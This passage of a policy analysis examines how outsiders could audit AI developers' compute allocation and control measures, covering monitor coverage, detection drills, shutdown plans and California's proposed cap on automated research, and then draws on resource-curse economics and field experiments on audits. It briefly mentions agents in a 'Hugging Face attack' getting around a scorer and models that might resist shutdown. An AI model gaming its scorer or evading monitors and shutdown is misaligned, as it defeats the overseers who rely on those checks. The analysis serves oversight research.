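Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company that has to stay below a limit has much more reason to distort its figures than one that only has to publish them. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even with that incentive, but no company has tested the method against people trying to mislead the auditor.

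If 6% means six percentage points of a developer's total compute, the fast developer in the example uses between 600,000 and 720,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research, and the slow one between 280,000 and 520,000. The reversal still holds, but it would become uncertain if the error in each share reached about nine points. A limit would be harder to enforce, because a developer that reported 20% might be using 26%, nearly a third more.

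Much of the error would come from classification, which requires judgement. Dean and Larsen say that capabilities research is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases. For example, research on how to supervise a model may also produce a more useful model. Their strict rule counts such cases as capabilities research. That makes it harder to pass off capabilities work as safety work, but under a limit it would also discourage safety research that makes models more useful.

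An earlier proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, tries to avoid the problem. Dean, Larsen and Lifland helped to write the forecasting group's scenario *AI 2027*, so these designs come from a small group of people. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work. A company that did capabilities research with the safety compute would fund that research alone but share the benefit with its competitors.

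Companies may keep their best code and models out of safety research if publishing the results would expose them, which would make the research less relevant to the systems that matter. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it only if the rule seemed to work. In its modelling, it assumes that the 25% of a company's compute set aside for safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% spent directly on capabilities would. Since only 5% is left for open capabilities research, the effective share for capabilities would be 10%, double the official one.

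Records can also be incomplete. An audit covers only the compute the auditor knows about, and a developer may benefit from work done on someone else's machines. Dean and Larsen count this among their biggest concerns and want companies to state explicitly that they are not relying on such work. A false statement would then at least have legal consequences.

The auditor also depends on the developer for access, for explanations of what a job was for, and often for payment. METR staffer Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The UN brief suggests that software could create audit trails that are difficult to falsify, and that checks built into hardware could also help. Auditors would then have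 to rely less on the company's records, but they would still have to judge whether an experiment was safety research.

### Auditing control

An audit of control would cover who or what may start a job, what the company logs, and who can stop a job that goes wrong. It would reveal different risks from an audit of allocation:

| | Allocation audit | Control audit |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Chip inventories, job logs, samples of classified projects | Permissions, records of alerts, tests of monitoring, shutdown drills |
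| Risks it could reveal | A rapid push towards more capable models, growing automation of research, very little compute for safeguards | Agents with too much access, jobs without an owner, alerts that nobody acts on, systems that staff cannot shut down |
| Risks it would probably miss | An agent that does serious damage with little compute | A well-run programme that is building a dangerous model |

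Dean and Larsen's database would help with both, although they designed it for allocation. Each monitoring entry links to the jobs being monitored, so an auditor could count the jobs that no monitor covered. If agents started a million jobs in a month and the monitoring entries linked to 990,000 of them, 10,000 ran without monitoring. The auditor could also list every research job that an agent launched and check whether that agent had permission to launch it.

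Coverage alone does not show that monitoring works. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff traced an alert correctly but let the tests continue. An auditor who checked only that a monitor existed and someone was on call would have found nothing wrong. To find the weakness, the auditor would have had to run a drill or review how staff had handled past alerts.

An auditor can measure a monitor's reliability with drills, secretly starting harmless jobs that break the company's rules and counting how many the monitor catches, but this takes many tests. If the monitor catches all 20 jobs in a drill, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it misses less than about 14% of such jobs. Showing with the same confidence that it misses less than 1% would take about 300 tests without a miss. The tests would also have to resemble what a capable agent would do, which is difficult to arrange.

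*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how outsiders might audit an AI company's practices. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI companies. Under the paper's proposal, auditors with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards, which is much closer to a control audit than to a count of chip-hours.

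Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest involves an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The highest, which is a goal and not yet available, would involve continuous verification that works even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels describe how thorough an audit is, so a company with a poor safety record could undergo a very thorough one. A regulator using audits to predict risk would therefore need the findings as well as the level.

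### What outsiders know about allocation now

Outsiders currently rely on estimates and occasional statements from developers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on running models for users. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments, other research and unreleased models rather than to the final training runs of the models that OpenAI released.

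The estimate suggests that a per-model threshold covers only a minority of a developer's research compute. But Epoch AI had to rely on press reports about OpenAI's finances, and its figures do not separate capabilities research from safety research. The 71% of spending that went to research and development is therefore not directly comparable with the 66% in Dean and Larsen's example.

Anthropic's figures from September 2026 are newer and include the breakdown that Epoch AI could not make. But the 6% for safety work is a share of Anthropic's research compute, not of its total compute, and it covers one week that Anthropic chose. An auditor could fix both problems fairly easily by choosing the week and requiring the company to report its total compute.

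OpenAI made the best-known promise about compute allocation in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this effort over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then cited unnamed people who knew the team as saying that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI has not published an account of what the team used, so outsiders cannot check these claims.

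The pledge was hard to verify partly because of its wording. It covered a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would become a small share of the company's total as it bought more. OpenAI also did not say how much the team would get each year, so a low figure in the first year would not by itself have broken the promise. A verifiable pledge would have needed a stated total, a timetable, a definition of what counted as alignment research, and someone outside the company with access to the logs. The employees who complained had none of these and could only describe what happened to their own requests for compute.

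One case is too little evidence to treat the apparently broken pledge as a warning sign of the incidents at the same company two years later, especially since other developers made no comparable pledge.

### Audit duties in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone furthest towards making outside audits compulsory. SB 315 would require them for large developers from 2028. The auditors would check whether a company follows its own safety policies, so they would examine compute only if the company had made a commitment about it. Dean and Larsen recommend that developers put compute disclosures in their safety frameworks, which would give an Illinois auditor figures to check.

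California has repeatedly considered requiring audits and then dropped the idea. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the largest developers to undergo third-party safety audits. An early version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's sponsors removed the audit requirement in response to opponents' concerns, and also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

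In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that prepare for audits without making AI developers undergo them. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess the safety of AI models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027.

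California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also commissioned recommendations for stronger rules. He presented the resulting report in Washington on 18 November. One of its aims is to ensure that auditors assess risks accurately and do not engage in what the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) calls "regulatory theater".

Under the plan, state-licensed evaluators would continuously oversee every large developer, in effect auditing its control over its models. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan, says evaluators would have full access to the people and information they need, and the state would see their findings without redactions. Companies would have to prove that they were complying, and if they could not, a court could stop them from developing models further until they did. They would also need a tested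 plan for shutting down their models, including if a model resisted or an outsider gained access to the shutdown controls.

The report also recommends that California consider assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. Assignment would remove much of the soft pressure that Saurous described, since an evaluator could not lose the job by displeasing the company. The evaluator would still depend on the company's cooperation to understand its systems. Wiblin says there are too few qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. The state might therefore have few to choose from at first.

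### California's proposed cap on automated research

California's proposals on compute concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors without human input. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute, including how much goes to AI that does AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. In Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), a supporter calls this a ban on recursive self-improvement, but the Governor's official summary proposes only the authority to cap the share of compute used for it.

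This share is narrower than Dean and Larsen's category of capabilities research because it leaves out work people do themselves. Its size depends heavily on what the law counts. Suppose an agent uses 100 chip-hours to design an experiment and then launches it, and the experiment takes 10,000. The company could report 100 chip-hours of automated research or 10,100. Counting only the agent's own hours would make the cap almost meaningless, but counting the experiment too would cover much of an ordinary laboratory's work if engineers routinely let agents launch their jobs. An auditor could calculate either figure from the links in Dean and Larsen's database, but lawmakers would have to choose which one the cap applies to.

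Wiblin says he cares most about the plan's compute provisions, but he warns that companies could relabel their work unless the law defines AI research carefully. Relabeling is also a problem for Dean and Larsen's shares, but it is more serious under a cap because the label determines what a company may do.

Some experts doubt that a cap is a good idea, even if regulators can measure the share correctly. The AI Futures Project argues that most of the delay from a fixed limit on research compute would come while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather slow progress later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. A cap would also let a company keep using a model that has misbehaved, when it should stop using that model altogether.

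For these reasons, the group suggests an alternative rule that would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. An auditor enforcing this rule would check which models the company used, without needing to add up how much compute they used. Although the group wants to regulate how companies allocate compute, it acknowledges that compute shares are only "imperfect proxies" for risk. It would therefore prefer, at least in theory, to limit each company's total risk as judged by outside assessors.

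The group also acknowledges that risk assessments are subjective, so a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit, by contrast, would apply to every frontier company equally. California's proposal falls in between, because the share is a number but the state would decide when the risk justified a cap.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes specifying in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what point. Once a company passed that point, the government would encourage it to move resources into serving users, developing applications or making further automation safer.

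Even so, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the benefits of slowing AI research outweigh the drawbacks. They worry that governments will implement the rules badly, put careful laboratories at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that others can misuse. These objections apply much more strongly to a cap than to disclosure. A company that publishes how it divides its compute bears some cost and reveals something to competitors, but it can continue its research.

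Companies could still challenge disclosure in court. Wiblin expects them to raise free speech claims and to argue that California is regulating conduct beyond its borders, and he thinks they could challenge the shutdown power on due process grounds. A federal law could also override the state's rules, although he considers that increasingly unlikely.

Timing may be a greater obstacle for supporters who expect research to become fully automated soon. A law that California passes in the ordinary way in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect when signed but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. Newsom wants the legislature to act within 30 days, according to *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills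 Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026).

His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has promised to move quickly. When he welcomed the report, he named safety standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority as priorities but, as Wiblin points out, did not mention the cap on automated research.

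## Cross-country evidence on resource wealth and institutions

Economists and political scientists have argued for three decades over whether a country's natural resources or its institutions better explain how it fares. Their data cover dozens of countries over long periods, whereas the AI incidents of 2026 come from a few companies in one year. None of this research concerns AI developers, so it cannot settle which measure of a developer better predicts risk. But it does show how to compare the effect of the amount of a resource with the effect of how it is managed, and where such comparisons go wrong.

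### Sachs and Warner's finding

In *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*, Sachs and Warner (1995) compared countries' natural resource exports as a share of GDP in 1971 with their economic growth from 1971 to 1989. Countries with high shares tended to grow more slowly. This remained true after Sachs and Warner controlled for starting income, trade policy, government efficiency and investment.

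Their 1997 revision of the paper covers 1970 to 1990 and counts farm products, minerals and fuels as resources. Its simplest regression, which controls only for starting income, gives a coefficient of −9.43 on the export share. The standard deviation of that share was 16 percentage points, so a country one standard deviation above another would grow about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly (9.43 × 0.16). After 20 years, it would have about 26% less GDP per working-age person. With the paper's smallest estimate, 0.62 points a year, the gap would be about 12%.

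The relationship between resource wealth and growth stayed negative when Sachs and Warner removed outliers, when they left out the oil exporters, and when they replaced the export share with mineral production or land per person. Among developing countries in the top quarter for resource exports, only Malaysia and Mauritius sustained growth of 2% a year, and both had fast-growing manufacturing exports. Sachs and Warner (2001) later noted that other researchers had classed natural resources among the ten most robust variables in studies of growth.

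They doubted that institutions were the main reason. An extra standard deviation of resource exports went with a rule-of-law score 0.88 points lower on a scale of 0 to 6, and they calculated that this difference would cut GDP at the end of the period by only about 7%. They favoured an explanation called Dutch disease, in which resource income raises demand for local services, this draws workers and capital out of manufacturing, and the country loses the learning that manufacturing brings. But their calculation tests only whether resources damage institutions, so the same amount of oil could still do more harm in a country whose institutions were already weak.

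### A model of producers and grabbers

*Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) models that possibility. In the model, a country has a fixed number of entrepreneurs, and each chooses between running a business as a "producer" and working full-time as a "grabber" to capture resource income, for example through corruption. Producers can also receive resource income, and the quality of institutions, λ, is a producer's share of it relative to a grabber's. Grabbers take all the resource income when λ = 0, while everyone gets the same share when λ = 1, so grabbing then has no advantage.

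If R is the country's total resource income, the payoffs are:

grabber's income = R / (number of grabbers + λ × number of producers)

producer's income = business profit + λ × grabber's income

Business profits rise with the number of producers, because a larger modern economy buys more of everyone's goods. Entrepreneurs switch activities until both pay the same or until all of them are producing. Everyone produces if institutions are at least as good as

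λ* = R / (R + P)

where P is total business profit when every entrepreneur produces. The required quality rises with R, so a country that finds oil may need better institutions than it had before, even if the old ones worked well enough.

In an invented example, a country has 100 entrepreneurs, institutional quality (λ) of 0.2, and resource income of 25. Each entrepreneur makes a business profit of 1 when all 100 produce, but only 0.96 when 80 do. At first the required quality is 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, so the institutions are just good enough. Resource income then rises to 43.2, which raises the required quality to about 0.30.

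| | Before the windfall | After, λ = 0.2 | After, λ = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource income | 25 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Producers | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Total business profit | 100 | 76.8 | 100 |
| Total income, without wages | 125 | 120 | 143.2 |

With the old institutions, the country receives 18.2 more in resource income but ends up 5 poorer. Grabbers give up their own business profits and reduce everyone else's, so the loss exceeds the windfall. With slightly better institutions, nobody switches to grabbing and the country keeps the full gain. In the model, raising λ beyond the required level does not change total income.

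### The quality at which the harm disappears

Mehlum and colleagues tested this on growth in 87 countries from 1965 to 1990, using Sachs and Warner's data. Their index of institutions runs from 0 to 1 and averages five ratings based on data from Political Risk Services, a company that assesses country risk. The ratings cover rule of law, quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, the danger of expropriation, and the danger that the government repudiates contracts.

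They first split the 42 countries whose resource exports exceeded 10% of GDP into halves by institutional quality. In the half with worse institutions, countries with more resources grew more slowly, and resource exports accounted for 35% of the variation in growth. In the half with better institutions, they accounted for almost none of it.

The main regression includes an interaction term, which is resource exports multiplied by institutional quality. It lets the effect of resources differ from one country to another:

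effect of resource exports on growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

The effect of resource exports on growth is zero where institutional quality is 14.34 / 15.40, or 0.93. Fifteen of the 87 countries were above that level, including Norway, Canada, Australia and the United States. When resource exports are higher by 10% of GDP, annual growth is about 0.66 percentage points lower for a country with institutional quality of 0.5, and about 0.97 points lower for a country at 0.3.

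The break-even figure is less secure than the two decimal places suggest. The article contains several other versions of the regression, and the same division gives quite different answers:

| Version | Resource coefficient | Interaction coefficient | Break-even quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main regression | −14.34 | 15.40 | 0.93 |
| Mineral production instead of all resource exports | −17.71 | 29.43 | 0.60 |
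| Without African countries | −10.92 | 11.01 | 0.99 |
| With controls for schooling, ethnic and language divisions | −16.25 | 19.01 | 0.85 |
| Older data on 71 countries, rule of law rated from 0 to 6 | −16.36 | 1.96 | 8.3 |

The last break-even point is above 6, the highest possible rule-of-law score. In that version, a perfect score would remove about 70% of the harm from resources. Mehlum and colleagues count the version as a confirmation because its interaction term is positive and statistically significant. That supports the claim that resources do less harm where institutions are better, but not the stronger claim that good institutions remove the harm entirely. Without the African countries, the interaction term just misses the usual standard of significance, probably in part because only 59 countries remain.

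Data on institutions improved the predictions very little. Resource exports, starting income and openness to trade explained about 50% of the variation in growth between countries, after adjusting for the number of variables. Adding institutional quality raised this to 52%, adding investment raised it to 69%, and adding the interaction between resource exports and institutional quality raised it to 71%. A regulator in a similar position could use data on institutions to learn a good deal about when a resource is harmful, but still not get much better at ranking countries by their future growth.

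### Dependence on resources as a result of weak institutions

Resource exports divided by GDP may not measure how many resources a country has. If two countries each export $10 billion of oil, but one has a GDP of $20 billion and the other $200 billion, their export shares are 50% and 5%. The first country looks ten times as rich in resources because the rest of its economy is small, which may be a result of weak institutions.

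In *The resource curse revisited and revised*, Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2008) distinguish resource abundance, the value of resources in the ground, from resource dependence, resource exports as a share of the economy. They argue that dependence is endogenous. In the working-paper version, they report that dependence does not affect growth and that abundance helps both growth and institutions. They call the curse a red herring there, but say only that it "may be" one in the published abstract.

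The Broker's *The resource curse hype* argues that countries with bad institutions attract little investment, so they grow slowly and go on depending on commodities. If that is right, a high share of commodity exports still predicts slow growth because it identifies countries with bad institutions, but closing the mines would not make those countries grow faster.

Sachs and Warner had considered something similar in 1997. They imagined two economies with the same resources but different policies. The one with worse policies would eventually have both a higher export share and slower growth, entirely because of its policies. To check for this, they added each country's growth in the 1960s to the regression, and the resource effect remained. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because bad institutions can take a long time to slow growth.

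Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010), in *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"*, replied that Brunnschweiler and Bulte's own measure is endogenous too, because the World Bank calculates the value of resources in the ground in proportion to what a country currently earns from them. Those earnings depend on how much the country explores and extracts. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke also found a mistake in the data and criticised the instruments, which are variables that are supposed to affect growth only through resources.

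Sachs and Warner had avoided reserve estimates for much the same reason. Experts at the US Bureau of Mines had told them that the estimates for many countries were a fixed multiple of production. Neither side has a measure of natural wealth that is clearly independent of what people have done with it. It is well established that resource dependence goes with slow growth, but whether it causes slow growth remains open.

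It also matters when resource wealth is measured. Mehlum and colleagues cite Botswana as proof that a country with good institutions can prosper from diamonds, which came to make up 40% of its GDP. According to Sachs and Warner, diamond exports were only about 5% of Botswana's GDP in 1970, because several mines opened later. Botswana, one of the best-known resource success stories, therefore counts as a country with few resources in 1970 data. The amount of compute a developer has can change much faster, as OpenAI's did in 2025.

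### Oil and democracy

Political scientists have had a similar dispute about whether oil keeps dictators in power. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued that earlier studies had confused the effect of oil with the effects of other lasting differences between countries. Using data going back to 1800, they followed each country over time and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic.

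Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced even $100 of oil per person in a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the long record has little to do with oil wealth. The table gives the yearly chance, in percent, that a country became a democracy:

| Period | Little or no oil | Oil worth over $100 per person | Oil worth over $500 per person |
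|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 | 0.74 |

Before 1980, oil made hardly any difference to a country's chance of becoming a democracy. Over the next 22 years, assuming constant yearly rates, that chance was about 56% for a country without much oil, 29% for an oil producer and 15% for a major producer.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments gaining control of oil profits. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Rulers could then pay for patronage and keep taxes low, which helped them survive the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s.

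They admit that they cannot prove this explanation. Oil prices also rose sharply in 1973–74 and again in 1978–79, so governments gained control of the oil and a great deal more money from it at about the same time. The estimated effect also depends on when it is assumed to have begun. If the break came in 1980, a one-standard-deviation increase in oil income lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it came in 1984, the drop is 4.7 points. Even with the later date, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores over time within oil-producing countries. This is enough to matter across a whole region, but a forecaster who knew only a country's oil income would predict its democracy score poorly.

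*Oil Is Not a Curse*, Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal's 2010 book on the former Soviet states, focuses on ownership. Andersen and Ross summarise its argument as being that oil leads to harmful outcomes only where the government has a dominant role in the industry. Andersen and Ross's own results are consistent with this, since oil had little visible effect on democracy while foreign companies controlled it. But ownership is a political choice, and a government bent on staying in power has an obvious reason to take over the oil industry, so state ownership may be partly a result of authoritarian rule.

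Haber and Menaldo examined 53 resource-reliant countries and judged that resources might have harmed democracy in only eight of them. Most had become more democratic. Andersen and Ross objected that countries without oil had democratized much faster over the same years, so the comparison needed both groups. It would be easy to repeat this error with AI companies. The record of AI incidents in 2026 lacks a proper comparison group because nobody watched small developers as closely as large ones.

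### Gross and net resources

Research on the resource curse is about whether a resource helps or harms its owner. A separate literature on international power compares predictors more directly, by testing which measure of a country's resources best predicts whether it wins conflicts. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley (2018) compares gross measures, such as GDP or the size of an army, with net measures, which subtract the costs of feeding, policing and defending a population. He finds that net measures more accurately predict the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years.

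In the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, one of Beckley's examples, China lost to Britain despite having more than twice Britain's GDP and defence budget, and 800,000 soldiers against a British force of 7,000. Beckley approximates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per person, which equals GDP squared divided by population. If China had twice Britain's GDP and 15 times its population, its score would be 4/15, or about 27%, of Britain's. Unlike GDP alone, this measure correctly predicts Britain's victory.

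Gross and net measures predict the same winner whenever one side is both larger and richer per person, so comparing them depends on cases in which a large, poor country faces a smaller, rich one. Britain against China is about as favourable to the net measure as a case can be, and a handful of similar cases could account for much of its advantage. Beckley also reports that his measure improves the fit of most of the recent studies he re-examined, but that is fit to data the studies already had, and forecasting new disputes would be a harder test.

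A net measure of resources counts what a country has left after its unavoidable costs, but it does not directly measure whether the government uses the remainder well. GDP per person may also be useful partly because rich countries tend to have better institutions. If so, it combines resources with institutional quality, which the resource-curse studies try to separate.

For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be its total compute minus the chips that serve customers or sit idle. In the earlier comparison of two invented companies, the one with twice as many chips had fewer left for capabilities research. Beckley's result therefore gives some reason to ask how a developer allocates its compute as well as how much it has. It gives no reason to audit permissions or incident response, because winning a dispute depends on capability, and a developer with a large net total could be careful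 or reckless.

### From countries to companies

Comparing compute with oil is speculative, because none of these studies includes a company and their outcomes are growth, democracy and victory, not accidents. Commentators sometimes make the comparison because both resources are expensive and a few owners hold much of the supply. But developers buy their compute rather than discovering it the way countries discover oil.

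What does transfer is a hypothesis about the form of the relationship. Mehlum and colleagues' results suggest looking at compute and controls together:

risk = a + b × compute − c × (compute × quality of controls)

If c is positive, each additional chip adds less risk at a well-run developer than at a badly run one. The equation is compatible with both rival views, since size affects risk and controls determine how much. In their model, the controls a developer needs should also rise with its compute, so a company could become riskier just by growing, without its procedures getting any worse.

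The model's mechanism applies less well to AI companies. Entrepreneurs in a country choose for themselves whether to produce or grab, whereas managers at a company decide who gets the chips and can order a team to stop. The Hugging Face attack is a loose parallel, since stuck agents gained more by getting around the scorer than by working honestly, but one episode that fits the model does not test it.

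The small number of AI developers would limit a proper test. The interaction term in the main regression had a t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 2.40 with 87 countries, and the usual minimum for statistical significance is about 2. With 12 developers and equally noisy data, the t-value would shrink to roughly 2.40 × √(12/87), or 0.9. A study of frontier developers would therefore probably miss an interaction as strong as the one among countries, and finding no interaction would be weak evidence that none exists.

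Measuring controls would be difficult too. Sachs and Warner report a correlation of 0.98 between one company's ratings of countries for rule of law and for bureaucratic quality, which suggests that the raters were recording a general impression of each country. Mehlum and colleagues cite Venezuela as a country whose dysfunctional institutions wasted its oil money, yet it ranks in the better half of the resource-rich countries on their index. An auditor's overall grade for a company's safety culture could have the same faults. Counts of jobs without an owner or alerts without a response would depend less on general impressions.

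Sachs and Warner's rule-of-law ratings also date from 1982, twelve years into the period of growth they are supposed to explain, so the raters could already see which countries were doing well. An audit done after a developer's incidents had become public would have the same problem.

Resource wealth may also change the institutions. Sachs and Warner found lower institutional scores in countries that exported more resources, while Brunnschweiler and Bulte found that resources in the ground went with better institutions. A companion article, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006), describes a "double resource curse", in which resources also worsen institutions that were already bad. A developer's wealth could likewise strengthen or weaken the controls it operates under, since it can pay for a larger security team or for lobbyists who oppose outside audits.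 If it does either, a regression that treats those controls as fixed will attribute to them effects that are partly due to the developer's size.

To get around this problem, some economists have predicted institutions from a country's latitude and from how many of its people speak a European language, on the theory that these reflect colonial history and not recent growth. In the work that Mehlum and colleagues cite, the interaction between institutions and resources remained strong with this method, but some estimates lost statistical significance in a smaller sample that used the death rates of early European settlers. No similar accident of history is known to have given some AI developers better controls than others. Researchers cannot randomly assign institutions to countries, but they have randomly assigned audits to firms and local governments, and those trials are better evidence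 on whether outside checks change behaviour.

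## Field experiments and firm studies on audits and controls

An audit can reduce harm without predicting which companies will cause it, because managers may behave better when they expect an inspection. Audit results predict harm if companies with poor results later cause more of it than companies with good ones. Evidence that audits deter misuse therefore doesn't show that their results predict harm, or vice versa.

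In an invented example, auditors give half of a group of developers a weak grade and the other half a strong one. Without audits, 10% of the whole group would have a serious incident in a year.

| | Incident rate, weak grade | Incident rate, strong grade | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that only deter | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Audits that only predict | 16% | 4% | 10% |

Audits that only deter prevent four in ten incidents, even though their grades have no predictive value. When audits predict incidents but don't deter them, somebody has to act on the grades to prevent any. Announcing an audit in advance helps deterrence but may make the grades less informative, because a developer can hide its faults before the auditor arrives.

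### Village roads and municipal budgets

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that, in 2003, were about to build roads of sand, rock and gravel with government grants, typically worth about $8,800. The central government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a public meeting. Olken assigned audits at random to whole subdistricts, because officials in a comparison village might otherwise have expected auditors from the next village to visit them too.

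Engineers who worked separately from the auditors measured the theft. They dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much material it contained, surveyed local prices and asked villagers about wages. Missing spending was the gap between the cost they estimated and what the village said it had spent. Some sand and gravel is lost even when nobody steals it, so Olken built four short test roads to measure the normal loss.

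About 27.7% of spending on the roads was missing in the comparison villages and 19.2% in the villages that expected an audit. If audits had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. When Olken included culverts, retaining walls and similar works, the gap was 9.1 points and more clearly significant. One version of the analysis for roads alone gave 4.8 points. His summary figure of about eight points is reasonable, but the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger.

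The improvement came from the threat of an audit. The final audits took place after the engineers finished measuring, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for a visit. Officials probably feared their neighbours more than the courts, since the auditors mostly found faults such as missing receipts, which would not support a prosecution. Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending was missing in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years.

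Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries to choose municipalities, then sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to check how the municipality spent federal money. Some municipalities have been drawn more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared these with municipalities facing their first audit in the same lottery. Earlier audits had been assigned at random, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

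Auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in the municipalities with an earlier audit. Avis and colleagues value this reduction at about 355,000 reais a year in an average municipality. The 8% estimate probably understates the programme's effect, because municipalities facing their first audit also knew about the lottery and could learn from their neighbours' audits. Where a municipality had a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour reduced its corruption by about 7.5%.

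Most of the effect seems to come from fear of punishment. An audit made a police operation or a mayor's conviction about 20% more likely, and in a model of mayors' incentives, legal and similar consequences account for 72% of the 8% fall in corruption. The 72% depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 8% comes fairly directly from the lottery.

The audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed forms or poorly stored medical equipment. The estimate is a fall of about 2%, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a 10% fall to a 6% rise. Mismanagement may therefore have fallen as much as corruption did.

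A weakness of the Brazilian study is that it measures corruption by the auditors' own findings, without an independent physical check such as digging up the roads. If mayors learn from their first audit how to hide theft, the second audit will find less even though they steal as much as before. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. Mayors did not switch between types of corruption or move spending to other sectors, and a second audit of the same sectors did not uncover less.

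In Indonesia, by contrast, some misconduct did seem to shift to an area the auditors didn't check. They checked accounts and construction but not hiring, and relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road in audited villages, compared with an average of 30% for all households. Olken thinks this was probably a substitute for stealing money, although some officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2022), in *Audits and Government Hiring Practices*, found the opposite in Brazil, where audited municipalities hired more on merit. This may be because Indonesian officials received a letter explaining what the audit would cover, whereas Brazilian mayors could not predict which projects the auditors would choose.

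It is less clear how often audits need to happen. Avis and colleagues describe another Brazilian trial in which the government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of purchases that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In Indonesia, a much larger increase in the chance of an audit reduced missing spending by about 30%. The two trials measured outcomes too different for a strict comparison, but the results fit Olken's suggestion that auditing a quarter or half of all projects might achieve most of the benefit. Predictable timing may be a bigger problem than low frequency, since politicians in Puerto Rico could anticipate audits, and the audits there reduced corruption only temporarily.

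### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Government employees carried out the audits in Indonesia and Brazil. In many industries, though, companies choose and pay their own auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat has used this system for polluting factories since 1996. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator.

The system barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. In practice, a factory could still buy a report for $200 to $300, often less than taking the measurements would have cost.

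Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement for two years. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. According to 3ie, a grant-maker that funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 of them entered the new system, which had four parts:

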